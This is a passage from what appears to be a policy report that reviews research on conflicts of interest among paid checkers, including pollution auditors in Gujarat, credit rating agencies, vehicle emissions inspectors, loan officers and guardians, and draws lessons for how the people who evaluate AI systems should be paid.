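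A larger experiment with 248 university alumni as advisers produced similar results: 39 per cent accepted the conflict when it was secret, and 16 per cent did when they had to disclose it. Voluntary disclosure worked about as well, with 23 per cent accepting the conflict and everyone who rejected it choosing to tell the advisee. But the experimenters told advisees when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, and outside a laboratory people may not notice that a disclosure is missing.

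These experiments are better evidence about lying than about sincere bias, because the advisers knew the right answer. Cain and Banker raise this objection to several other studies that found disclosure helpful. In some, advisers gave figures they knew were outside the possible range, so feedback exposed them as liars. In others, an advisee could trigger a penalty that caught every bad adviser. A doctor who overprescribes a sponsor's drug may honestly think it suits the patient, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. Cain helped run the 2005 experiment, so he has a position to defend. But the objection seems right for AI, because an evaluator who underestimates the danger of a new model can usually point to real uncertainty.

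How well disclosure works also depends on the setting. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, replicated and extended the coin-jar study and found that a disclosure requirement improved people's decisions when unbiased advisers were also available. When a conflicted adviser's advice was not biased, disclosure could hurt people by leading them to discount good advice. Having an unbiased adviser mattered most, but people were poor judges of when they needed one, so Robertson doubts that markets will supply enough. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars, with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

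Disclosure therefore seems most useful for AI overseers who can refuse the money. An evaluator with several funders might turn down a developer's fee rather than disclose it. An employee paid partly in shares has less choice, and disclosing the shares might only make the employee feel that everyone has been warned.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

Laboratory experiments cannot show whether a reform would work at real companies. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They compared what auditors reported with what actually came out of the companies' pipes and chimneys.

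Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The plants chose and paid the auditors themselves, an arrangement known as inspected-party-pays. An audit team visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Each team had to meet technical standards, renew its certificate every two years, and audit no more than 15 plants a year. It could lose its certificate for a false report. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row. A plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity.

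The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit ($480 at the time), and some audits cost as little as $200. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

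The trial covered all 473 plants in the industrial regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to the audits under study. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
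| Independent check | Very little | Back-checks on 20 per cent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |

In a back-check, staff from an independent engineering college visited the plant unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew that plants could be back-checked but not which ones. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000. An auditor earned nothing extra when a plant produced more or passed its audit, so this was not output-based pay.

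Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system. For soot and dust, auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit and 73 per cent as in a narrow band just below it. The back-checks found 59 per cent of plants over the limit and 19 per cent in the band. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant complying.

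Some of the gap could have an innocent explanation, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day, while the back-checks were a surprise. But advance notice cannot easily explain why so many readings fell just under the limit, or how auditors could afford to take them at that price. It also does not explain the difference between the two groups, since plants in the new system knew the audit dates too.

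The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 percentage points to about 5. For soot and dust, auditors in the new system still put 39 per cent of plants in the band just below the limit, while the back-checks found only 14 per cent there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. This result also suggests that a profession can look dishonest because ordinary firms are responding to the way their customers hire them.

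### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had not submitted an audit, to see whether better reporting had reduced it. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

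The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not significant either. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, many of which probably stayed above the limit. The way the regulator used penalties can explain this. It used its severest measures, threatening closure or cutting off the power, in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where its inspectors found pollution less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit. An honest report was therefore much riskier for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit.

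The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had evidence that the high readings were real. They tentatively estimated the reform's benefits at about $7,300 per plant and its costs at about $1,300.

Changing the auditors' pay did not stop plants from avoiding audits. About 30 per cent of plants in each group submitted no report in a given year, and there were signs that these included especially dirty plants under the old system. AI developers can avoid evaluation even more easily when admitting evaluators is voluntary.

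### Which part of the reform worked

The new system arrived as a bundle, and the trial cannot show how much each part contributed. There were too few plants to test the parts separately. It would be wrong, for example, to cite Gujarat as proof that paying checkers from a common fund makes them honest. The trial does contain some clues:

- **Accuracy pay.** Reports were already more truthful in the first year, so the rest of the bundle had an effect without it. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. This suggests that the pay helped, but only if nothing else changed for one group and not the other at the same moment.
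- **Back-checks.** After a back-check at one of their plants, auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. The evidence for this is tentative.
- **The higher fee.** Firms that worked under both systems had the extra income in both, but reported more honestly only under the new one. Simply having more money was therefore not the reason. Fear of losing well-paid work may have been.
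- **Random assignment and the central pool.** Both began together at the start and applied to every plant in the new system, so the trial has no way to separate them from each other or from the back-checks.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform probably needed each other. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would win more business, even with occasional back-checks. If nobody checked the work, auditors could keep the higher fee, or share it with the plant, and go on inventing numbers. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to skip the work. The need for checks agrees with Becker and Stigler's argument that a high wage deters corruption only when there is some chance of being caught. In Buenos Aires hospitals, too, higher wages reduced corruption in purchasing only when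 audits were reasonably likely.

Several AI proposals call for pooled assignment, in which developers pay into a common fund and a third body uses it to hire evaluators. The Gujarat trial tested a similar arrangement, but the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. The trial therefore shows how auditors behave when the plant isn't paying them, but not whether plants would keep contributing to a fund that pays for audits that may report unfavorable findings about them.

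### Output-based pay for loan officers

Banks provide better tests of output-based pay than the Gujarat experiment, where auditors did not earn more when a factory produced more. A loan officer has to check whether an applicant is likely to repay, but often receives a commission for approving the loan.

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) asked 209 loan officers in India to judge real past loan applications. The researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. Under one pay scheme, officers earned a bonus for every loan they approved, whether or not the borrower had repaid it. Under another, they earned money for approving a loan that the borrower had repaid and lost money for approving one that had gone bad.

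Officers who stood to lose from bad loans examined applications more thoroughly and made more profitable decisions. Pay linked to results can therefore improve checking, much as Alchian and Demsetz would predict, if the checker shares in losses as well as gains. The benefit was weaker when the experiment delayed the officers' pay or protected them from losses. Both conditions are common for people who oversee AI, since harm may take years to appear and no employee could pay for a disaster.

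The pay also seemed to change what the officers believed. They rated the same loans as less risky under the more permissive forms of pay. In the negotiation experiment by Moore and colleagues, however, the type of pay did not significantly affect private valuations. The results are compatible, since the earlier experiment had few agents, all of whom had a client to favour. The loan officers' result is probably the better guide to the effects of commissions, because it comes from a larger group of professionals doing a familiar task.

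Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a large American bank that began paying some small-business loan officers according to the volume of loans they made, while others kept a fixed salary. Officers on the new pay found more applicants, as the bank wanted, but they also approved more doubtful loans, and more borrowers defaulted. They relied on favourable figures in the application and gave less weight to warning signs they could notice only by dealing with the applicant.

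This is the kind of distortion that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. The bank could easily count loans but could not easily see how carefully an officer had weighed misgivings about one. It had also combined selling and checking in one job. Someone who is paid per document to approve AI-drafted documents is in a similar position, especially if faults would show up only on a slow second reading.

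### Output-based pay for tax collectors

Output-based pay looks better when the output is what the employer wants. *Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2016) reports a trial that randomly divided 482 tax districts in Punjab, Pakistan, between ordinary salaries and three bonus schemes for property-tax collectors. The bonuses gave collectors, on average, about 30 per cent of the revenue they raised above a benchmark. One scheme rewarded revenue alone, and the others also took account of how accurately the collectors assessed properties or how satisfied taxpayers were.

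After two years, districts with bonuses collected about 10 per cent more than the others. Rewarding revenue alone raised collections the most, by about 14 per cent. Accuracy and taxpayers' satisfaction were little worse than under the schemes that rewarded them directly. A government that needs money could reasonably call this a success.

The extra revenue in Punjab came from a small number of properties whose owners began to pay tax on the true value. Most owners in the bonus districts paid no more tax, but reported paying higher bribes. This is probably because many collectors were already taking bribes to keep a property's official value low. The bonus made an honest assessment more valuable to the collector, so an owner had to offer a larger bribe to prevent it, which fits Tirole's model of collusion.

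The collectors were lenient, at the public's expense, towards owners who should have paid more tax, and also used their authority to extract money from the same owners. A simple audit of revenue would have shown the improvement but neither of these failures.

An overseer with a share of an AI system's revenue would usually lose money by enforcing the rules, whereas the Punjab tax collectors earned their bonus by enforcing them. The commission for approving loans is a closer comparison. A payment for every fault found would be more like the Punjab bonus, and would need some protection against overseers who ask for bribes to overlook faults.

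### Long relationships, rare disasters and large stakes

Experiments are usually too short to show what happens when an overseer and a supervised party know each other well. The agents who met their clients in the Pittsburgh negotiation spent only a few minutes together, and the coin-jar experiment lasted six rounds. Even Gujarat's trial ended after two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over time, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. Random assignment could also be costly where a checker needs a long time to learn the business, and they suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. An evaluator of frontier AI probably needs that time too, but would also form the kind of relationship that random assignment is meant to prevent.

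It is also hard to test whether a reform prevents rare disasters. A factory pollutes every day, so a second inspector can repeat the measurement the following week. But if an accident happened at one plant in 1,000 each year and a reform halved that risk, a trial as large and as long as Gujarat's would have, on average, about 0.5 accidents under the old system and 0.2 under the new one. Most likely, neither group would have an accident, and the trial wouldn't show whether the reform had worked.

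Experimenters can partly get around this by creating the fault themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and then sees whether the inspector reports it. Similarly, a regulator could plant a fault in a copy of an AI model and give it to evaluators under different forms of pay. This would show whether they look carefully and report what they find. It would show less about dangers the regulator had not thought of, and evaluators might be more careful if they suspected a test.

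The sums were also small. The dot experiments offered advisers at most $10, and the most accurate auditors in Gujarat earned about $350 more per audit than the least accurate. By comparison, Amodei's stake in Anthropic is worth billions of dollars. How behaviour changes over such a range is not obvious. Larger sums increase the temptation, but they also attract journalists, lawyers and regulators, and a rich person may care more about reputation than about another million dollars. Experimenters could not settle this by raising the payments, because the harm would have to grow too, and no ethics committee would allow that.

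## Ratings, audits and inspections compared by who pays

Records of past ratings, audits and inspections can cover the long relationships and large sums that experiments cannot. Bond issuers, car owners and factories have paid for their own ratings and inspections for decades, while other raters and inspectors did similar work paid for by someone else. But who paid was not assigned at random. If auditors find fewer faults at factories that pay them, the auditors may be lenient, or those factories may have fewer faults. How much a comparison proves depends on how well the researchers could rule out such differences.

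### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings by buying the agencies' books, but those who hadn't paid could get the ratings from those who had, according to the magazine Financial History (2015). In 1970 Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. This is an inspected-party-pays arrangement, usually called the issuer-pays model in finance.

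For four years, Moody's and S&P rated the same bonds while charging different people. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's until it began charging issuers, and then raised its ratings until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

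A change in the economy or in regulation should have affected Moody's ratings too, so it cannot easily explain why S&P's ratings caught up. S&P also raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in high fees or had low credit quality, where an agency or an issuer had the most to gain from a generous rating.

The main rival explanation for the higher ratings is that companies share more confidential information with agencies they hire. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that the more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. After the switch to issuer pay, these agencies also became better and faster at predicting defaults than agencies that charged investors. If S&P had only been flattering its new clients, its predictions should have become worse. Both explanations could be partly right, because an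 agency with better information can rank companies more accurately and still rate most of them too generously. AI evaluators may face a similar trade-off, since developers control access to unreleased models.

Later comparisons between agencies give mixed results. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, whose subscribers pay for its ratings. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to recognise that a company might default, even after allowing for its policy of avoiding frequent changes. Rapid Ratings also ranked companies by risk more accurately.

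However, the two agencies differ in much more than who pays them, and comparisons of other pairs give different results. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Charging the users of a report instead of its subject helps only if the users want it to be accurate, and investors have their own biases. Regulations often require investors such as insurers to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so an investor who wants a high-yielding bond may also want the agency to call it safe. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields.

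### The price of a downgrade

It is more informative to watch how one agency treats one client when the cost of a downgrade to that client changes. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) does this using loans that tie the borrower's interest rate to its credit rating, often in uneven steps. Under a $2.25 billion credit facility that Disney arranged in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A- could cost it about $225,000 a year. The agency receives none of this money, but its client would prefer not to pay it.

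Rating agencies were more reluctant to downgrade a client when doing so would cost the client more. An increase of one standard deviation in the cost reduced the quarterly chance of a downgrade by 0.67 percentage points, or 26 per cent of the average rate. When agencies did downgrade, they took longer if the cost was high. The effect was stronger when the agency's own rating determined the interest rate, especially for potentially more profitable clients.

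Herpfer and Maturana tested several innocent explanations:

- **Confident managers.** Managers who expect their company to do well may accept loans with steep penalties for a downgrade. But the result also held within individual loans, after the borrower had agreed to the terms, and these companies did not later outperform others.
- **Hidden bad news.** Borrowers facing a costly downgrade may conceal their problems from the agency. The pattern persisted when commodity prices collapsed, although everyone could see that the affected companies were in trouble.
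- **Repaid debt.** Borrowers might reduce their debts to avoid an expensive downgrade, but the cost of a downgrade was unrelated to how much debt they issued.

These checks make this the strongest of the rating studies, though it covers only companies with loans of this type. It also suggests that penalties after a scandal may not change much. S&P and Moody's paid large settlements to the US government for inflating the ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and both recommitted to impartial ratings. But the agencies' reluctance to issue costly downgrades stayed roughly the same from 2001 to 2016.

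The banks that made these loans seem to have understood the problem. They charged interest margins about 6 per cent higher when the average cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. They also sold these loans sooner and more often than other loans. Later buyers, such as mutual funds, did not demand the same compensation, so lenient ratings may do the most harm to investors who know little about how agencies earn their money.

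### Vehicle inspectors competing for customers

A rating agency that downgrades a client risks losing it to a competitor. Vehicle inspection shows the effect of having more competitors. New York State requires emissions tests and fixes their price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Private garages, dealers and petrol stations carry out the tests. They cannot compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars.

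Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They checked whether stations passed more cars when there were more other stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. The average pass rate was 93 per cent.

| Cars or stations compared | Difference in pass rate for each extra station nearby (percentage points) |
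|---|---|
| All, with no adjustments | +0.07 |
| All, adjusted for the car's model, age and mileage, and for area and year | +0.09 |
| Cars built from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars built in 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Stations open for more than a year | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Luxury cars | No significant difference |

An increase of 0.07 points means that roughly one in every 100 cars that would have failed now passes. Extra competitors raised the pass rate only for cars built before 2001. The test reads faults from the car's own computer. A mechanic can erase the faults, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which finish only after the car has been driven for some time. The rules let the older cars take the test with two unfinished checks and newer cars with only one, so older cars are much easier to pass dishonestly. Cars in crowded areas might be in better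 condition in ways the adjustments miss, but that would not explain the difference between older and newer cars.

Stations might also learn to cheat from their neighbours, whether or not they compete. To test this, Bennett and colleagues looked at stations that only inspect their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a power company. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours. Where there were no other stations nearby, their pass rate was about 4 percentage points lower than that of public stations, after the same adjustments. Work vehicles may wear out faster, but the result is a reason not to assume that an organisation will always go easy on itself.

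Most of the inspectors earned an hourly wage rather than commissions, so this leniency probably came from their employers' hopes of future business. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the following year, and the station could lose servicing and repair work worth far more than the test fee. For a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, that work cost over $2,200 a year. Paying inspectors a flat wage does little to prevent leniency if their employer still depends on pleasing the people it inspects.

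The small effect of an extra competitor is only part of the effect of letting drivers choose and pay, because even a station with no neighbour had customers who could drive further. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found signs of larger-scale manipulation when a state tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles that should have been newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rules changed.

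Leniency persisted in New York despite official checks. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Reporting was much more honest with back-checks in the Gujarat trial, but the plants there had also lost the power to choose their auditors. For AI, the emissions results suggest that more evaluators could make leniency worse if developers choose among them. Extra evaluators would not create the same pressure if a third party assigned the work.

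### Factory auditors paid by suppliers or buyers

Clothing brands and other multinational companies use auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow a code of conduct on matters such as working conditions. Sometimes the company pays for the audit, and sometimes the supplier does. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) analysed nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid.

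This fits the pattern in ratings and emissions tests, but the records leave more room for other explanations. A well-run factory may pay for its own audit to impress buyers, while a brand may pay when it suspects trouble. The number of violations in a report also doesn't show how many the factory actually had. In Gujarat, by contrast, a second team measured the same pollutants at the same plants. Whoever pays for an audit often also chooses the auditor, and *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* notes that the separate effects of paying and choosing are unclear.

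Hugill and colleagues also found fewer reported violations when members of the audit team had visited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training. The first result could mean that familiarity makes auditors lenient, or that the factory had fixed the problems they found earlier. The second suggests that some missed violations have little to do with money, since a poorly trained auditor may miss a blocked fire exit no matter who pays.

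Short and Toffel reviewed this and other research on private inspectors in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* and concluded that inspectors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the client, can sell it other services or face more competition. At least the last two conditions applied to New York's emissions stations.

Independence from the buyer is not always an advantage either. Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020) used the internal records of a global clothing brand in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* and found that the brand's own auditors performed better than independent ones. An outside auditor may want to please the factory or save effort with a superficial inspection, and a brand can supervise its own employees more closely. A flat fee alone does not solve this problem of motivating auditors to investigate.

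This result is weak support for AI developers' internal safety teams. The brand's auditors were inspecting another company's factory, and the brand could switch suppliers if they found problems. A developer's safety team inspects its own employer's product, so a bad finding costs the employer sales.

### Risk officers inside banks

Banks are a closer comparison to internal safety teams. A bank's chief risk officer tries to limit dangerous lending and trading that other staff earn money from. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) built an index of how strong and independent risk managers were at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies. The index includes signs of the chief risk officer's standing, such as their pay compared with the chief executive's.

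Banks that scored highly before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less risk of extreme losses during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. The final version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which covers 1995 to 2010, found that banks with higher scores in one year had less risk of extreme losses in the next.

A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky loans, in which case the officer would deserve little of the credit. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time and allowing for the possibility that past risks had shaped later controls. They also accounted for how strongly the chief executive's pay depended on performance. But a new chief executive who preferred safer lending could still have changed both the controls and the loans.

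The index does not show that raising a risk officer's salary makes a bank safer, because high pay is partly a sign of status and comes together with other forms of authority. The index also does not separate a fixed salary from a bonus that grows with the bank's profits. An officer in name only may achieve nothing, and *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* points out that a bank might treat legally required risk committees and officers as a nuisance.

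The banks also had a lot to lose from bad loans. A strong risk officer protected shareholders' money, which gave the board a reason to listen. An AI safety officer would probably have similar support when a fault threatened the developer's survival, but less when most of the damage would fall on outsiders.

### When reputation protects honesty

Auditors and rating agencies have long answered these worries by pointing to their reputations. If an auditor is lenient, investors may stop trusting its signature, and then nobody would pay for it.

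DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, tested critics' concern that auditors who earned large sums from a client, particularly for other services such as consulting, would be afraid to issue a going-concern opinion, a formal warning that the company may not survive. They found no significant link between these warnings and fees for auditing, fees for other services or the two combined. The result held when they allowed for the possibility that fees and warnings influenced each other.

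*Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* repeated the test on 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013. All were in serious trouble, so there was less doubt about whether a warning was appropriate. Fees again had no significant relationship with whether the auditor had given one.

These studies are good evidence against the idea that a bigger fee buys a more favorable opinion. They are much weaker evidence that having the inspected party pay is harmless, because all of the auditors were paid by the companies they audited. If depending on a client made every auditor somewhat lenient, comparing large fees with small ones could miss the effect. Going-concern opinions are also among the decisions auditors are most likely to be blamed for, because a company's collapse is public and often comes soon after the audit, and the auditor's name is on the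 report.

Concern for its reputation deters a checker from leniency, since it could lose other clients, but only if someone is likely enough to discover a resulting error and trace it to the checker. Delay weakens this threat because the people who wrote the report may have collected their bonuses and left before anyone discovers the error.

Emissions testing fails on both counts. Nobody can see which car made the air worse, let alone which station passed it. Drivers choose the station, and many want a lenient one, so a reputation for strictness is a disadvantage.

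Credit ratings fall in between. An ordinary company's default is easy to see, and anyone can look up its earlier rating. But during a boom even weak borrowers can usually repay, so generous ratings look accurate until the economy weakens. Agencies had rated securities built from mortgages and other loans for more than 20 years before a crisis first tested that market. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* reports that these securities were Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, and that they defaulted far more often than other investments with comparable ratings. Investors kept relying on issuer-paid agencies even after the scandal that followed. Qin and Zhou found that markets react more strongly when an issuer-paid agency changes a rating than when Egan-Jones does.

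AI errors also vary widely in how soon they are discovered and how easily they can be traced to the overseer who missed them. If an accountant approves an AI-prepared tax return with an obvious mistake, the client may hear from the tax office within months and will know whom to blame. An evaluator who overlooks a model's ability to help someone build a weapon may face no consequences for years, because nobody has tried to use it. If someone does, investigators may not be able to tell which model helped, and several evaluators may have approved models with the same ability.

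## How guardians are paid and what abuse has been documented

Guardians have less reason than auditors or rating agencies to worry about their reputations, because a ward cannot simply dismiss or replace a guardian. Courts, public auditors and journalists have documented individual cases of abuse in detail, but there are hardly any reliable statistics.

### How a guardianship works

State law governs guardianship in the United States, and practice varies between courts and even between judges. Florida's procedure shows the usual steps. The Orange County Comptroller's *Audit of the Orange County Clerk of Court's Administration of the Guardianship* (2021) describes how it works in and around Orlando:

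1. Someone petitions the court to appoint a guardian. This is often a relative or a public agency, but a professional guardian can also do it.
2. A committee of three examines the adult and makes a recommendation. If the judge finds the adult incapacitated, the judge appoints a guardian of the person, of the property, or of both.
3. A guardian of property takes control of the ward's money and has 60 days to file an inventory of everything the ward owns.
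4. The guardian and the guardian's lawyer ask the court to approve their fees, and attach an itemised list of their work. The money comes out of the ward's assets.
5. Every year, the guardian files an account of the ward's income, spending and remaining assets.
6. Court clerks audit the inventory and the accounts within 90 days and report any problems to the judge.

This normally continues until the ward dies or regains capacity. *Adult Guardianships*, by Uekert and Van Duizend, explains that an adult under full guardianship loses the right to manage money, sell property, make medical decisions, marry, vote and sign contracts. Courts are supposed to prefer a limited guardianship, which leaves the ward some of these rights. In 2009 a committee on probate law in Utah complained that courts ended a person's right to make decisions "with all the procedural rigor of processing a traffic ticket".

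Florida law calls for judges reviewing a fee to consider the hours the work required, the usual local rate, the results, and the ward's property and income. But when the comptroller looked at 111 fee petitions from guardians and lawyers, 93 per cent left out the nature and value of the ward's property. A judge reading one of these petitions could see whether the hours looked plausible, but would have to search the rest of the file to learn whether the ward could afford the fee.

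The clerks who checked guardians' accounts in Orange County had little time or training for it. The four assigned to guardianship also answered phones, served at the front counter and performed weddings. The job required a high school diploma and a year of office experience, but no knowledge of accounting. In 14 cases that the comptroller reviewed, guardians reported about $1.25 million of spending without adequate receipts or other proof. Roughly two thirds of it was for the wards' housing, so most of the spending may well have been legitimate, but the clerks could not have told from the files. In nine of 31 cases, lawyers received almost $60,000 of wards' money in total without the court's approval. The clerk's office disputed some of the findings and told the comptroller that it had since changed many of its procedures.

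### Why wards pay for overbilling

Suppose a guardian bills a ward for ten hours of unnecessary work at $65 an hour. To recover the $650, the ward would have to notice the charge, find a lawyer, and pay the lawyer from an estate that the guardian controls. The guardian may also be able to charge the estate for the legal costs of defending the bill. After these expenses, even a ward who won could easily end up with less money than if they had not challenged the bill.

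Guardians can overbill through legal work. In *Guardianships* (2010), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, describes a professional guardian in Washington State who hid a man's will from the court and his family. She kept filing motions that went against his written wishes, which generated $20,000 in legal fees for her.

Guardians can also hide false hours by spreading them over several wards. WFTV's *9 Investigates central Florida legal guardians* reported that one guardian claimed almost 30 hours of work in two days, divided among three wards. If she split the time evenly, each ward's bill showed a plausible total of about ten hours, and a clerk would have had to compare all three files to see how unlikely the combined total was. The investigation also found a $117 charge for mailing bills and a client whose bill had reached $24,000 before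 a judge assigned the guardian to the case.

Relatives sometimes object on a ward's behalf, particularly if they expect to inherit. But some wards have no close family, and many of the complaints GAO collected came from relatives who said the guardian had shut them out of decisions.

The fees also give a guardian a reason to prolong the guardianship, because they stop when the ward regains the right to make decisions. Every state lets wards apply to have their rights restored, but the National Council on Disability's *Beyond Guardianship* found that this rarely happens. Many wards have dementia and will not recover, so the low rate does not prove that guardians are obstructing restoration. But a ward who has recovered may depend on the guardian for the information, transport and money that would help them apply.

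### The federal review of closed cases

The Senate's Special Committee on Aging asked GAO whether abuse by guardians was widespread, and in 2010 GAO reported that it could not tell. It found hundreds of allegations from 45 states and the District of Columbia between 1990 and 2010, mostly about money, but could not establish how many were true. No organisation it contacted kept a national record of guardianships or of complaints about them.

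GAO then examined 20 closed cases in which a court or agency had found someone guilty or liable within the previous 15 years. In these cases, guardians had stolen or otherwise improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 wards. GAO selected cases involving professional guardians, agencies with several wards, or family members or others who had caused large losses. It also considered the location, the number of victims and whether federal benefits were involved.

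Because GAO selected its 20 cases in this way, they show how abuse happens but not how common it is. GAO could have found the same cases whether one guardian in ten or one in 10,000 was dishonest.

Excessive fees are only part of the problem. Most of the large losses in these cases came from theft. A Colorado accountant moved $1 million of a 101-year-old woman's money into his own company and made improper or fake loans of almost as much to his family and friends. A court ordered him to repay more than $2.5 million, but by June 2010 he had repaid $4,366. In California, two workers in a publicly funded guardian's office stole $97,000 from wards. Changing how guardians are paid would probably do little to prevent such theft.

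Other guardians took advantage of holding several roles at once. A social worker in Kansas was a woman's guardian, conservator, therapist and landlord, so he could sell services to her and approve the payments himself. According to a federal court order, he paid himself more than $102,000 from her inheritance, partly for supposed therapy. He later received a 30-year prison sentence for crimes that included sexually and physically abusing people in his care. An agency in Alaska paid up to 16 times the necessary price for a veteran's mental health services and charged him twice for the same services.

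The guardian in Washington State who filed the needless motions also failed to visit another ward for almost eight months. She received disciplinary letters about both cases but remained the guardian of 86 people. This looks like neglect caused by a large caseload, although GAO did not establish that her caseload was the reason.

In 12 of the 20 cases, courts failed to supervise guardians properly after appointing them. One conservator in Colorado went three years without filing the interim reports that would have shown the court what he was charging. The court's examiners told the ward's family that they had neither the time nor the knowledge to deal with it.

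### Why nobody knows how common abuse is

GAO again found in *Elder Abuse* (2016) that the extent of abuse by guardians was unknown. The most thorough attempt to measure it since then is a four-part study funded by the Justice Department. For *Summary of the Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (2023), Teaster, Wood and colleagues reviewed almost four decades of research, court decisions and news reports, and questioned state court officials. None of the officials could say how many cases of abuse their courts had confirmed.

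Courts mostly learn of abuse from guardians' own reports, complaints, adult protective services and court visitors who check on wards. But guardians may fail to file their reports or file false ones, most states have no formal complaint process, and few courts send visitors. When a court does confirm abuse, the finding often stays in a paper or electronic file that nobody can search.

Some courts cannot count their guardianships. In an interview for *Scan of the Guardianship Abuse and Fraud Data Landscape* (2023), one expert said that courts in their state mark a case as closed when the judge appoints a guardian, because the state rates judges on how quickly they finish cases. Yet the court's duty to supervise the guardian is only beginning. The researchers also sent a survey to more than 200 people with relevant knowledge, but only 34 answered any of it. Officials at the courts with the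 worst records may have been the least able to reply.

The study also casts doubt on whether professional guardians are the main offenders. Some of the officials said most of the suspected fraud their states had investigated involved relatives serving as guardians. In news reports, financial exploitation more often involved powers of attorney, which let one person act for another without court supervision. Relatives often serve without charging fees, so control of the money may matter more than how the guardian is paid. But this evidence consists of officials' impressions and news reports, and relatives may be easier to catch than professionals who know how to write a convincing bill.

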